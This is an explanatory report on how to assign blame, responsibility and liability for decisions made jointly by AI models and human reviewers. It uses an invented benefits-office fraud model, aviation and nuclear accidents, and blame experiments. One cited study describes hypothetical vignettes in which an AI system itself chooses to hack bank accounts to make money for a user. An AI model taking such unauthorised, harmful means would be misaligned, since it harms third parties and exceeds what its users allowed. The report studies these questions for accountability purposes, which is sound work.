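# Attributing responsibility for decisions made jointly by AI systems and human staff

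## Joint decisions and what it means to be responsible for one

A joint decision is one to which both a model's output and a human's judgement contribute before it takes effect. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies make such decisions. When one of them harms somebody, attributing responsibility means working out what caused the harm, who deserves blame and who has to remedy it.

The running example is an invented benefits office where a model flags claims as fraudulent and a caseworker confirms or clears each flag. A caseworker confirms a flag on an eligible claimant, who then loses payments. The office's managers have to work out what went wrong and who is responsible. The caseworker can say that the model flagged the claim, and the company that built the model can say that the caseworker was there to catch the model's mistakes. Both statements are true, so knowing who confirmed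 the flag is not enough to settle who is responsible.

In this report, the caseworker is the reviewer, the member of staff who can accept, change or reject the model's output. The company is the provider, which develops the AI system or puts it on the market. The office is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work and employs or directs the reviewer.

### Four ways of sharing a decision

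How much the reviewer could have done about the error depends on how the deployer divided the work. In the loosest arrangement, the model advises and the human decides. For example, a caseworker investigates a claim and consults a fraud score as one piece of evidence among several. The caseworker controls what to look at, what to ask the claimant, and the outcome, but doesn't control the score and can't fully control how it affects their reading of the rest of the file.

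The benefits office uses a tighter arrangement, in which a caseworker approves each output. The caseworker can only confirm or clear a flag, and has no say in which claims the model flags and perhaps none in what evidence appears beside the flag. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how decision support affects the people who oversee AI, describes how restricting an overseer's options can make decisions safer and more accurate but risks undermining the overseer's moral responsibility for them. The study also warns that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. A "clear" button that requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature would come close to one if the "confirm" button beside it required neither.

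Under a third arrangement, the model decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a human reviewer. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) represents this as two causal paths. In the first, the model's output becomes the final decision and no human sees the case. In the second, the reviewer weighs the original data together with the model's output. The reviewer controls only the referred cases. Whoever designed the referral mechanism controls which cases are referred, and a model that is confident when it is wrong will refer too few.

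Last, the human may monitor the system and intervene. Control then depends on noticing problems in time. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode, with an operator on board to watch it, struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Uber and Arizona's authorities also bear some of the moral culpability. Uber had chosen to use public roads to test features that were not yet safe, and the authorities had made the tests possible in order to attract technology companies.

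The label on an arrangement can be misleading about how much control a person has. A caseworker who officially decides each claim, but only has time to skim it, may have no more real control than someone who watches a system decide claims automatically.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

"Responsible" has at least three meanings that matter to the managers. Causal responsibility means having made a difference to the outcome, whether or not one deserves blame. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which requires enough control and knowledge. Legal liability means being required by law to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

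A person can make a difference to a decision without deserving blame for it, and can also deserve criticism for conduct that made no difference. Suppose the flag rested on a wage record that belonged to another person with the same name, and the caseworker's screen showed only a total. The caseworker made a difference by confirming the flag, since clearing it would have kept the payments going. But nothing on the screen gave any reason to clear it, so blame seems unfair. Suppose instead that a caseworker confirmed the same flag without reading the screen. The carelessness deserves criticism, but it changed nothing for the claimant, because a careful caseworker would also have confirmed the flag.

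Liability can differ from both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The office might therefore owe the claimant money even if none of its staff did anything wrong. The model plainly affected the outcome, but it has no money to pay the claimant, and on the dominant philosophical accounts it is not an appropriate target of blame.

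### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, control and knowledge. In an influential account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the control condition guidance control and give it two parts. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would lead the agent to recognise strong reasons to act otherwise and act on them. The process must also be the agent's own, which excludes manipulation and, on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reading, strong nudging. For the caseworker, the test is whether their way of handling flags would have led them to clear this one if the file had contained good evidence of eligibility. If they would have confirmed it whatever the file contained, the process did not respond to reasons. They may still be to blame, depending on how they came to work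 that way and whether they or their managers chose it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person must be aware of to be blameworthy, at least on a first pass: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Each applies to office work. For example, a caseworker who believes that "confirm" opens an investigation, when it actually stops the money, does not know what they are doing in the relevant sense. One who thinks that only a supervisor can clear a flag does not know the alternatives.

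Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it, and most philosophers accept that culpable ignorance is not a complete excuse. If the caseworker threw away the guidance on what the button does, the blame attaches first to that act, but if the office never wrote any guidance, it attaches to the office. Philosophers disagree about how far back this reasoning can go. Some hold that a person is blameworthy for ignorance only if they knowingly did wrong earlier, a standard so strict that very few people would be to blame. Others require only that the person had the information somewhere in mind or could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A workplace inquiry will almost certainly have to use the looser standard, because it can check what training and warnings a caseworker received far more easily than what the caseworker was thinking.

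### The responsibility gap

If blame needs control and knowledge, there may be harms for which nobody has enough of either. Matthias (2004) named this worry in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, so an operator who runs it within the specification can predict what it will do and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This division fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither party supplied or can inspect. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and an important meeting goes ahead without them. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn from the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that society must either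 give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

Matthias considered joint decisions as a way to close the responsibility gap. Discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer, he called it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed the idea because the system was meant for places without experts; with an expert beside every machine, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." The benefits office has the human experts he thought would be missing. But he also held that supervision fails when the machine has an informational advantage over the human, or works too fast for one to follow. A model that compares a claim with the whole caseload has such an advantage over a caseworker who sees one file. A joint decision can therefore still leave a responsibility gap,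 even when a human signs it.

Matthias's argument centres on systems that learn while in use, which limits its scope. A fraud model that the provider trained once and then froze does not drift in this way, and someone could have tested it before the office switched it on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and they accept that gaps can arise without a learning machine. Large bureaucracies, for example, already produce harms to which many people each contribute a little, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

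In the culpability gap, no one can legitimately be blamed. In the moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain themselves to others, as when the caseworker cannot tell the claimant why the claim looked fraudulent because the caseworker does not know. In the active responsibility gap, people do not see their obligation to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to meet it. For example, an engineer at the provider may think wrongful stoppages are the office's responsibility.

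The remaining gap, in public accountability, bears most directly on a benefits office. Public bodies owe citizens an explanation of what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research showing how digital systems shifted discretion from caseworkers who met claimants in person to the IT specialists and data analysts who turn legislation into software. Private firms often do this work, and it is seldom open to public scrutiny. In some US states, contractors could not or would not explain why their welfare systems had made mistakes.

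### The reply that somebody can always answer

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, so no responsibility can be lost to it. Instead, designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for verifying its outputs. This argument shows that the model cannot share the blame, but not that any human had enough control and knowledge to deserve it, which is the point in dispute.

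Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, gives a more careful version, in which the problem is that too many people are responsible. He defines responsibility as answerability, a duty to give one's reasons to those affected. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His model case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on, and the parents are entitled to hear what happened and what care he took. For an autonomous lorry, Kiener looks for people in a similar position among the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

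On this view, the caseworker, the managers and the provider in the benefits office all had some duty to guard against wrongful stoppages, and each of them who helped to cause this one owes the claimant an explanation. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault as a form of moral responsibility. Even if he is right that it is one, the culpability gap remains, since a person can be fully answerable without being at all to blame. But if his argument works, the office must tell the claimant more than that nobody was at fault.

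Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters. They compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. The objection seems right for now, though it would weaken as standards of care developed.

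### Meaningful human control

Arguments about responsibility gaps arise after harm has occurred, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what a system must be like to prevent such a gap. They adapt guidance control to humans and machines working together, and call the result "meaningful human control", a phrase taken from the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for this kind of control, because a person can be present and able to intervene but lack the information, options or capacity to respond properly.

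Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including the humans, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They express this as counterfactuals, statements of what would have happened had one thing been different. In the benefits office, the system would stop the payments if the claimant were committing fraud and would not stop them if the claimant were eligible, across a wide range of circumstances. A good score on past cases does not guarantee this. They cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies well, but did so by detecting snow in the background. A fraud model might likewise be detecting frequent changes of address rather than fraud.

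Tracing, the second condition, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a system can fail this condition without any ill will. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that its users are responsible for its effects, while the users accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. If the provider's engineers and the office's caseworkers held these same beliefs, nobody would satisfy the condition.

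Users must therefore check whether the system allows them to do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check unduly difficult. A caseworker who sees that the screen hides the evidence and says nothing for a year has a weaker excuse than one who complained in the first week.

A system can satisfy both of the account's conditions and still do wrong if the people directing it want the wrong thing. For example, an office that wanted to cut payments to eligible people could have excellent control over its model. Tracking also requires somebody to decide whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough, and no technical test can settle those questions.

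### What an inquiry can find

In the benefits office, payments stop only when the model flags a claim and the caseworker confirms the flag. Both therefore made a difference in every wrongful stoppage, so causal responsibility alone cannot distinguish between explanations. The managers also need a standard for each party: what a sound model would have produced from the same data, what a competent caseworker would have done after seeing the same screen, and what a careful office would have set up. An inquiry that applies these standards can reach five findings, and more than one may hold at once.

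- **The model was at fault.** It produced an output that a sound model would not have produced, and a competent reviewer in that position would have accepted it. The inquiry then turns to the provider, or to the deployer if it supplied bad data or used the model for something it was not built to do.
- **The reviewer was at fault.** The caseworker had the evidence, the time and the authority to clear the flag, and confirmed it anyway.
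- **The harm came from the interaction.** This is the part of the harm that neither the model's fault nor the reviewer's would have produced alone. A caseworker might have read the file correctly without the flag and misread it with the flag attached, as happens in automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output or to miss what it fails to flag.
- **The organisation was at fault.** The office set workloads that ruled out proper checks, hid the evidence, or bought a model that it could not evaluate. Inquiries that stop at the reviewer miss this, and turn the reviewer into what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.
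- **The error was unavoidable.** Every party met its standard and the claimant lost payments all the same.

The last finding appeals most to everyone except the claimant, so it needs a strict test. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin call an outcome inevitable if it would also have occurred with a human deciding alone. This test is too easy to pass, because a caseworker working alone might have missed the same mismatched wage record that a phone call to the employer would have exposed. They also hold the reviewer responsible for an inevitable error if the model had referred the case, which fits causal responsibility much better than blame. Under a stricter test, a loss would be inevitable only if no precaution that the office or the provider could reasonably have taken would have prevented it. For such losses, Matthias's answer for blameless accidents is that society bears the cost through taxation or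 insurance. A benefits office is already funded that way, so it can start by repaying the claimant.

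## Why blame tends to fall on the nearest human

Fault in the reviewer is the easiest finding for an inquiry to reach. The caseworker's click is the last human act before the payments stop, and the office's system probably records who made it and when. Several people made the earlier decisions that shaped the click, such as what the screen would show and how many flags each caseworker would handle. An inquiry can therefore blame the caseworker because the click was easy to find, even if a competent caseworker would have done the same.

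### Elish's argument

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known account of how blame tends to fall on the nearest human. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

When automation takes over most of a task, the operator has less control, and the job is reduced to watching the system and stepping in when it fails. On an Airbus, for example, the pilot steers through a computer, which in normal operation overrides any input that would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

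US federal rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as automation does more of the flying. Elish notes that this wording has not changed for decades and that courts have consistently upheld it. Certification widens the gap between responsibility and control. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed. Yet people are bad at emergency handovers. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that skills fade when a machine does the work.

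Blame falls on the operator partly because early accounts of an accident appear before anyone has studied the design, the training or the management, when the operator's last act is already known. In these accounts, "human error" generally means the operator's error, not the designer's. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for instance, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault. Fuller investigations may complicate the first account without replacing it.

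The same thing could happen in the benefits office without anyone planning it. Suppose the provider's contract promises a certain accuracy and requires a caseworker to review every flag. If the model meets its accuracy target and an eligible claimant still loses payments, only the caseworker can have fallen short under the contract.

### Three Mile Island

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off cooling water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because a worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

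The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story about the nuclear regulator's report began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. It later emerged that the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running, and that workers had tested the valves under instructions that cut corners to save time and money.

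The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems at the plant and recommended more attention to how people interact with equipment. It also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. This is probably true, since the emergency pumps would have kept running if the operators had left them alone. But the operators might not have made that mistake if a gauge had shown the real water level, or if managers had shut the reactor down to fix the pipe. The operators' mistake is no reason to leave out what other people could have done differently.

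### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down.

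The aircraft's design made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, brought the readings back into range and set the warning off again.

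French investigators reported in 2012 that the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems had all contributed to the accident. Elish found that American news outlets led with the pilots' loss of control. A typical news story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

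The French courts took much longer to reach a view. According to a summary by the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. The Jakarta Post's *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2023) reported that the judges found four negligent acts by Airbus and two by Air France. They still acquitted because "no certain causal link" between the errors and the crash could be proven (quoted in DW's *France*, 2023).

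On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, fined each the maximum of €225,000, and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reported. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The court did not rule out errors by the pilots, but Madec said "nothing can be held against them".

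*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists the faults the court found and, for most of them, states what would have gone differently without the fault. The crew would have been able to react properly if a message had explained the origin of the failure in its first seconds, or if Airbus had already introduced a stall recovery procedure. Airbus had classed the sensor failure as "major", and a more serious classification would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. Airbus had also been slow to inform airlines. Air France had trained its crews inadequately for the situation and had made too little use of reports from crews who met the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash.

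The conviction may be overturned. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). Airbus (2026) objects that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at both stages, and wants the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, to review the legal questions.

### What the conviction does to the argument

Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and set legal liability aside, so a court that looked beyond the pilots does not refute the argument. But the case does limit how far the argument applies, because it shows that a legal system can shift blame first placed on operators to the manufacturer and the employer, even when the operators made the last mistakes.

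Elish had already described a case in which the operators did not end up with the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a well-publicised accident. The history of Flight 447 fits this, though correcting the first account took almost 17 years and a judgment of more than 400 pages. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), a statement by the French pilots' union, says the union joined the case because it found it unacceptable to hold the pilots solely responsible. A caseworker facing a disciplinary meeting next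 month is unlikely to have that much time or support.

The two judgments also suggest that blame can be misplaced because distant causes are harder to prove, which has little to do with newspapers. Both courts thought the companies had been negligent, but they disagreed over whether the negligence had certainly caused the crash. The nearest human's act is usually the easiest to connect to the harm because little happens between them, whereas a training decision or a safety classification works through many later events. An inquiry that demands the same certainty about every link will tend to clear the more distant parties even if nobody is biased against the operator. In the benefits office, it is much easier to show that the payments stopped because the caseworker confirmed the flag than because a manager approved a badly designed screen two years earlier.

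A workplace inquiry should be wary of copying the word "solely". The pilots' decision to pull the nose up affected what happened to Flight 447, so they had causal responsibility even if they deserved no blame. Only the companies were on trial, and the court could hold them liable without dividing responsibility among everyone who contributed.

### Experiments on blame

Elish's cases, two accidents and a counterexample, illustrate the argument but cannot show how common misplaced blame is. Several experiments have tested how ordinary people assign blame when a human and a machine act together.

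Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered while the other monitored and could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. In some versions, only the monitoring driver made a mistake, by swerving a car that was on a safe course. In the first study, 786 participants rated the drivers' blame and causal responsibility. Making that mistake raised a driver's ratings by 64 points on a 100-point scale, with no reliable difference between humans and machines.

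In other versions, the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, but participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. The gap arose because they judged a machine less harshly when it shared control with a human. A machine that was steering scored 57 when its monitor was human and 68 when the monitor was another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases. These versions are the closest to the benefits office, where the model wrongly flags a claim and the caseworker fails to clear it.

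A second study with 382 participants found the same gap of about 17 points, but three further studies found smaller gaps, from under 3 to about 11 points. The gap was smallest in the largest sample, of 2,000 people. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. People may also blame a human who lacked control. IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* describes a study at TU Delft, a Dutch university, which found that the driver gets most of the blame even for such crashes.

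*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of 1,801 online participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake, such as discriminatory lending, while processing loan applications at a bank. The description did not reveal which member was at fault. Some participants read that the team was a human and an AI system, others that it was two humans. They then used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two members.

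The human's share was higher with an AI partner in all four studies. When participants in the first study imagined themselves in the team, they took an average share of 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a colleague, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). In the second study, participants judged somebody else, and the gap was 13 or 14 points for serious harm (d = 0.71; the paper's text and table differ by a point) and 11 for a filing error (d = 0.60). In the last two studies, the gaps were 9 to 10 points, with d between 0.40 and 0.52. The researchers did not preregister the studies, so readers cannot check the analyses against an earlier plan, but an effect that appears in all four is unlikely to be a fluke.

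Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning that participants thought the human had more freedom to act than the AI. In the second study, this perception accounted for a little under half of the gap. The effect did not seem to depend on whether people believed the AI had a mind or felt that AI threatened their worth at work.

### Where the experiments disagree

Other experiments have found the opposite. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, with 50 participants, a user asked the system to make money and the system chose hacking as the means. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45 (d = 0.66, calculated from each participant's paired ratings).

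The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided. When the user ordered the hacking, the result reversed, with the user scoring 87 for blame and the AI 47. When the AI chose the means, or both the goal and the means, it again scored higher than the user. In the third study, the roles were swapped. An AI asked a human to make money, and the human decided to hack the accounts. That human scored about 94, whereas the AI that made the same choice had scored about 74. People will therefore blame an AI heavily for its own choice, but they blame a human more for the same choice.

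An older study, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), found hardly any difference in how much people blamed AI and human agents. Its two experiments, with about 200 people each, used real bail cases and scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US courts. In one, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another human; in the other, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Participants also saw the AI and human agents as causing the outcome to a similar degree, but gave humans more responsibility for the task itself, including the duty to protect defendants' rights or prevent new crimes.

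Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what participants knew about the mistake. If one party clearly chose to do wrong, people blame that party, as they blamed the hacking AI and the driver who swerved into a pedestrian. People most clearly place extra blame on the human when both parties made a mistake or nobody could tell which one had. Most disputed joint decisions are like this, at least at the start of an inquiry.

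The studies also compared different things. Awad and Levine compared a human and a machine in the same crash, while Lima and colleagues compared an AI adviser with a human adviser. Lima and colleagues did not ask how much to blame the judge who followed the advice, so their results cannot show whether blame shifts from a machine to the person who acts on its output, which is the question for the benefits office.

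The way participants record their answers can also affect how much blame the human receives. On a slider between two parties, any blame taken off the AI goes to the human, and Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants no way to blame the bank or the company that supplied the system. If people believe, as many philosophers do, that an AI system cannot deserve blame, they can assign it only to the human on such a slider. Carro and Lagnado collected a separate rating for each party, and in their fourth study they added the developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, significantly so when the AI had chosen the means.

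None of these experiments had a correct answer, so they cannot prove that participants blamed the human too much. The participants were members of the public who read short invented or adapted cases, with no file to examine and nobody to interview. Still, the experiments give an investigator good reason to doubt a first impression, particularly when there is little evidence about who made the mistake.

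### When the operator really is at fault

The main objection to Elish's concept is that it can excuse people who deserve blame. Almost every mistake at work involves some poor design, pressure or missing training, so a careless caseworker could claim to be a moral crumple zone as easily as a blameless one.

Elish concedes that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the pilots of Flight 447 should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall. The concept also covers only people whose control was limited, so anyone who uses it as a defence has to show what they could not see or do.

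The three accidents differ in how much the operators knew and could do. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of the malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. According to Elish, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had enough information to react, but the system had left them poorly prepared to use it. They therefore had the weakest excuse of the three groups, yet theirs is the case in which a court said that nothing could be held against the operators. People who agree about the facts can evidently disagree about how far poor preparation excuses a mistake, and Elish offers no measure for settling that disagreement.

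The objection is therefore right about loose uses of the concept. A caseworker who could have seen the mismatched wage record and cleared the flag is not a crumple zone. But an inquiry that finds a caseworker careless should still ask why nobody else caught the error, since replacing only the caseworker will not make the claimant any safer.

### Checks for an investigator

An investigator can guard against misplaced blame by describing what each party actually controlled before naming any error. In the benefits office, those parties would include the caseworker, the supervisor who set the workload, the people who designed the screen, the manager who bought the model and the provider's engineers. For each, the investigator writes down what they could have changed, what they knew and when. Carro and Lagnado's fourth study supports this approach, because participants judged the user less harshly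 when they also had a developer to consider.

How parties are listed can also distort judgements. In their fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions. In cases where the AI had chosen the means, this description lowered the user's causality rating from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. An investigator should therefore list parties by the decisions they controlled, and should not reduce the caseworker's share merely because the provider has several departments.

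If the caseworker did make an error, the next step is to identify what kind. Elish quotes Jerome Lederer, a leader in aviation accident investigation, who objected in 1974 that the label "pilot error" did not explain why accidents occurred. He wanted investigators to distinguish errors induced by the aircraft's design from those due to ignorance, deliberate departures from good practice, the environment, or psychological and social causes. In an office, a deliberate departure from good practice most directly implicates the caseworker. If the error was due to ignorance, an investigator would check the training records, and if the screen's design induced it, the investigator would look at who approved the screen.

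The Paris Court of Appeal's list of faults suggests a way to test each criticism. The investigator completes the sentence "if this party had done X, then Y would have happened", and applies this test to the caseworker as strictly as to everyone else. For example, "if the caseworker had checked the wage record, they would have cleared the flag" is a fair criticism only if the caseworker could have opened the record.

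The findings of Nyilasy and colleagues suggest rewriting the draft with an experienced colleague in place of the model. If the investigator would blame the caseworker less for confirming the colleague's mistaken note than for confirming the model's, the difference needs a reason. A warning to staff that the model was often wrong about a certain kind of claim could be a good reason.

Finally, somebody who doesn't know the outcome should draft the account of the caseworker's conduct. In the bail experiments, participants credited advisers and decision-makers with more skill and authority when the defendant did not reoffend, though nobody could have known that at the time of the decision. The evidence is indirect, because the files of defendants who reoffended may also have looked different, but the precaution takes little work. The office can give a colleague the disputed file and several from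 cases that turned out well, with the complaint and later correspondence removed, and ask what a competent caseworker should have done in each. The investigator still needs the outcome to work out what caused the loss, but should keep the colleague's draft unchanged so that readers of the final report can see which criticisms appeared only after the outcome was known.

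## What to record about each joint decision

Most of these checks depend on facts that are hard to recover later. By the time a claimant complains, the provider may have replaced the model and the office may have redesigned the screen. A caseworker who has since handled thousands of flags won't remember this one. The office therefore has to decide in advance what to record.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that incomplete records can mislead by suggesting that a problem lies in the wrong place. For example, if an office logs every click a caseworker makes but not who set the workload, an inquiry that relies on the log will identify only the caseworker's part in the decision.

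### Decision provenance and reviewability

Decision provenance is a record of the data, systems, people and steps that led to a decision. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) adapted the idea from research computing, where scientists record how they produced a dataset so that others can reproduce the result. They focused on decisions that pass through several organisations. Data usually becomes hard to follow once it leaves the organisation that collected it, so a fault can cause harm far from its source without anyone tracing the harm back to it.

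A provenance record covers each step in a decision and names the organisation in charge of it. For example, an employer might report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to a matching service. The matching service attaches them to the wrong claimant, the provider's model flags the claim, the caseworker confirms the flag, and the payment system stops the payments. The record also covers later uses of the decision. If a debt-recovery team took the confirmed flag as proof of an overpayment, restoring the payments will not be enough to put things right.

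Software can collect much of this automatically. Developers can write code that logs chosen events, but this misses anything they did not think of. Alternatively, the underlying platform can record all the data that passes through it, which misses less but produces very large records. Neither method captures what staff were thinking, which, as Singh and colleagues note, somebody has to enter by hand.

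Reviewability extends the record to the organisation's own choices. Cobbe and colleagues derive it from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision properly rather than whether the outcome was right. They divide a system's life into four stages. Commissioning records cover why the office wanted a fraud model, what risks it assessed and what it agreed with the provider. Model-building records cover the training data, the tests and the definition of success. Decision-making records cover staff training, inputs and outputs, what users saw and did, and what happened afterwards. Investigation records cover audits, the changes that followed, and what the organisation disclosed to whom. Many of these documents are written once per system, so the record of a single decision only needs to cite them.

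An easier option would be to store an explanation of the model's output, such as "undeclared earnings contributed most to this score". Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations help engineers, but argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions of the people using it. In the case of the mismatched wage record, the explanation would be accurate, because the model did respond to earnings, but it would leave out that the earnings belonged to somebody else and that the caseworker had two minutes to decide.

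The records also have to describe what people actually did, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. For example, an instruction in the manual to open the wage record is not evidence that a caseworker opened it.

### What each field is for

The model's version identifies which system produced the flag, which matters if the provider updated it the week before. The input is the exact data the model received, and an investigator can use it to tell whether the fault lay in the model or the data. With both the version and the input, an investigator can also replay the case by running the same model again on the same data. The output is what the model recommended, and the confidence is how strongly it recommended it. If the system looks up documents before answering, the record also needs a list of the documents it retrieved, because a sound model can go wrong by relying on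 guidance that the office has withdrawn.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a medical system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to every option. The probabilities of rejected options are worth keeping because a reviewer who saw them on screen had more reason to hesitate if the recommended option was only slightly more probable than the next one.

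A record of what the screen displayed shows whether the caseworker could have known about the error. The order in which items appeared matters because a flag shown before the evidence can influence how the caseworker reads it. The default option shows which action took the least effort. Offices probably omit these fields more than any others, since the provider keeps the model's log, the case system records the clicks, and nobody thinks of the screen as evidence. Cobbe and colleagues call this kind of omission "unwitting opacity".

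The reviewer's identity or role shows who had the authority to decide and what training they had. A judgement the reviewer enters before seeing the AI's output shows what they thought without it. The files they opened show which evidence they consulted, and the time they spent shows whether they could have read it. The record also includes what they did and what they say they relied on.

Actions are most informative when recorded in order. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a sample record about a faulty machine, in which the system scored a broken sensor at 0.91 as the cause and a broken linkage at 0.84. The reviewer rejected one argument because it did not apply to the machine's serial number, added evidence that a new sensor had not fixed the fault, and authorised "linkage". The record gives the scores before and after these steps, so a reader can see that the reviewer's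 changes lowered the sensor's score to −1.02 and left the linkage's the same.

The remaining fields describe the setting. Caseload shows how much time the caseworker had, targets show what managers rewarded, and the policy on overrides (decisions that depart from the model's output) shows what consequences the caseworker faced for disagreeing with the model. Managers control all three, so without these fields the record would omit the managers' part in the decision.

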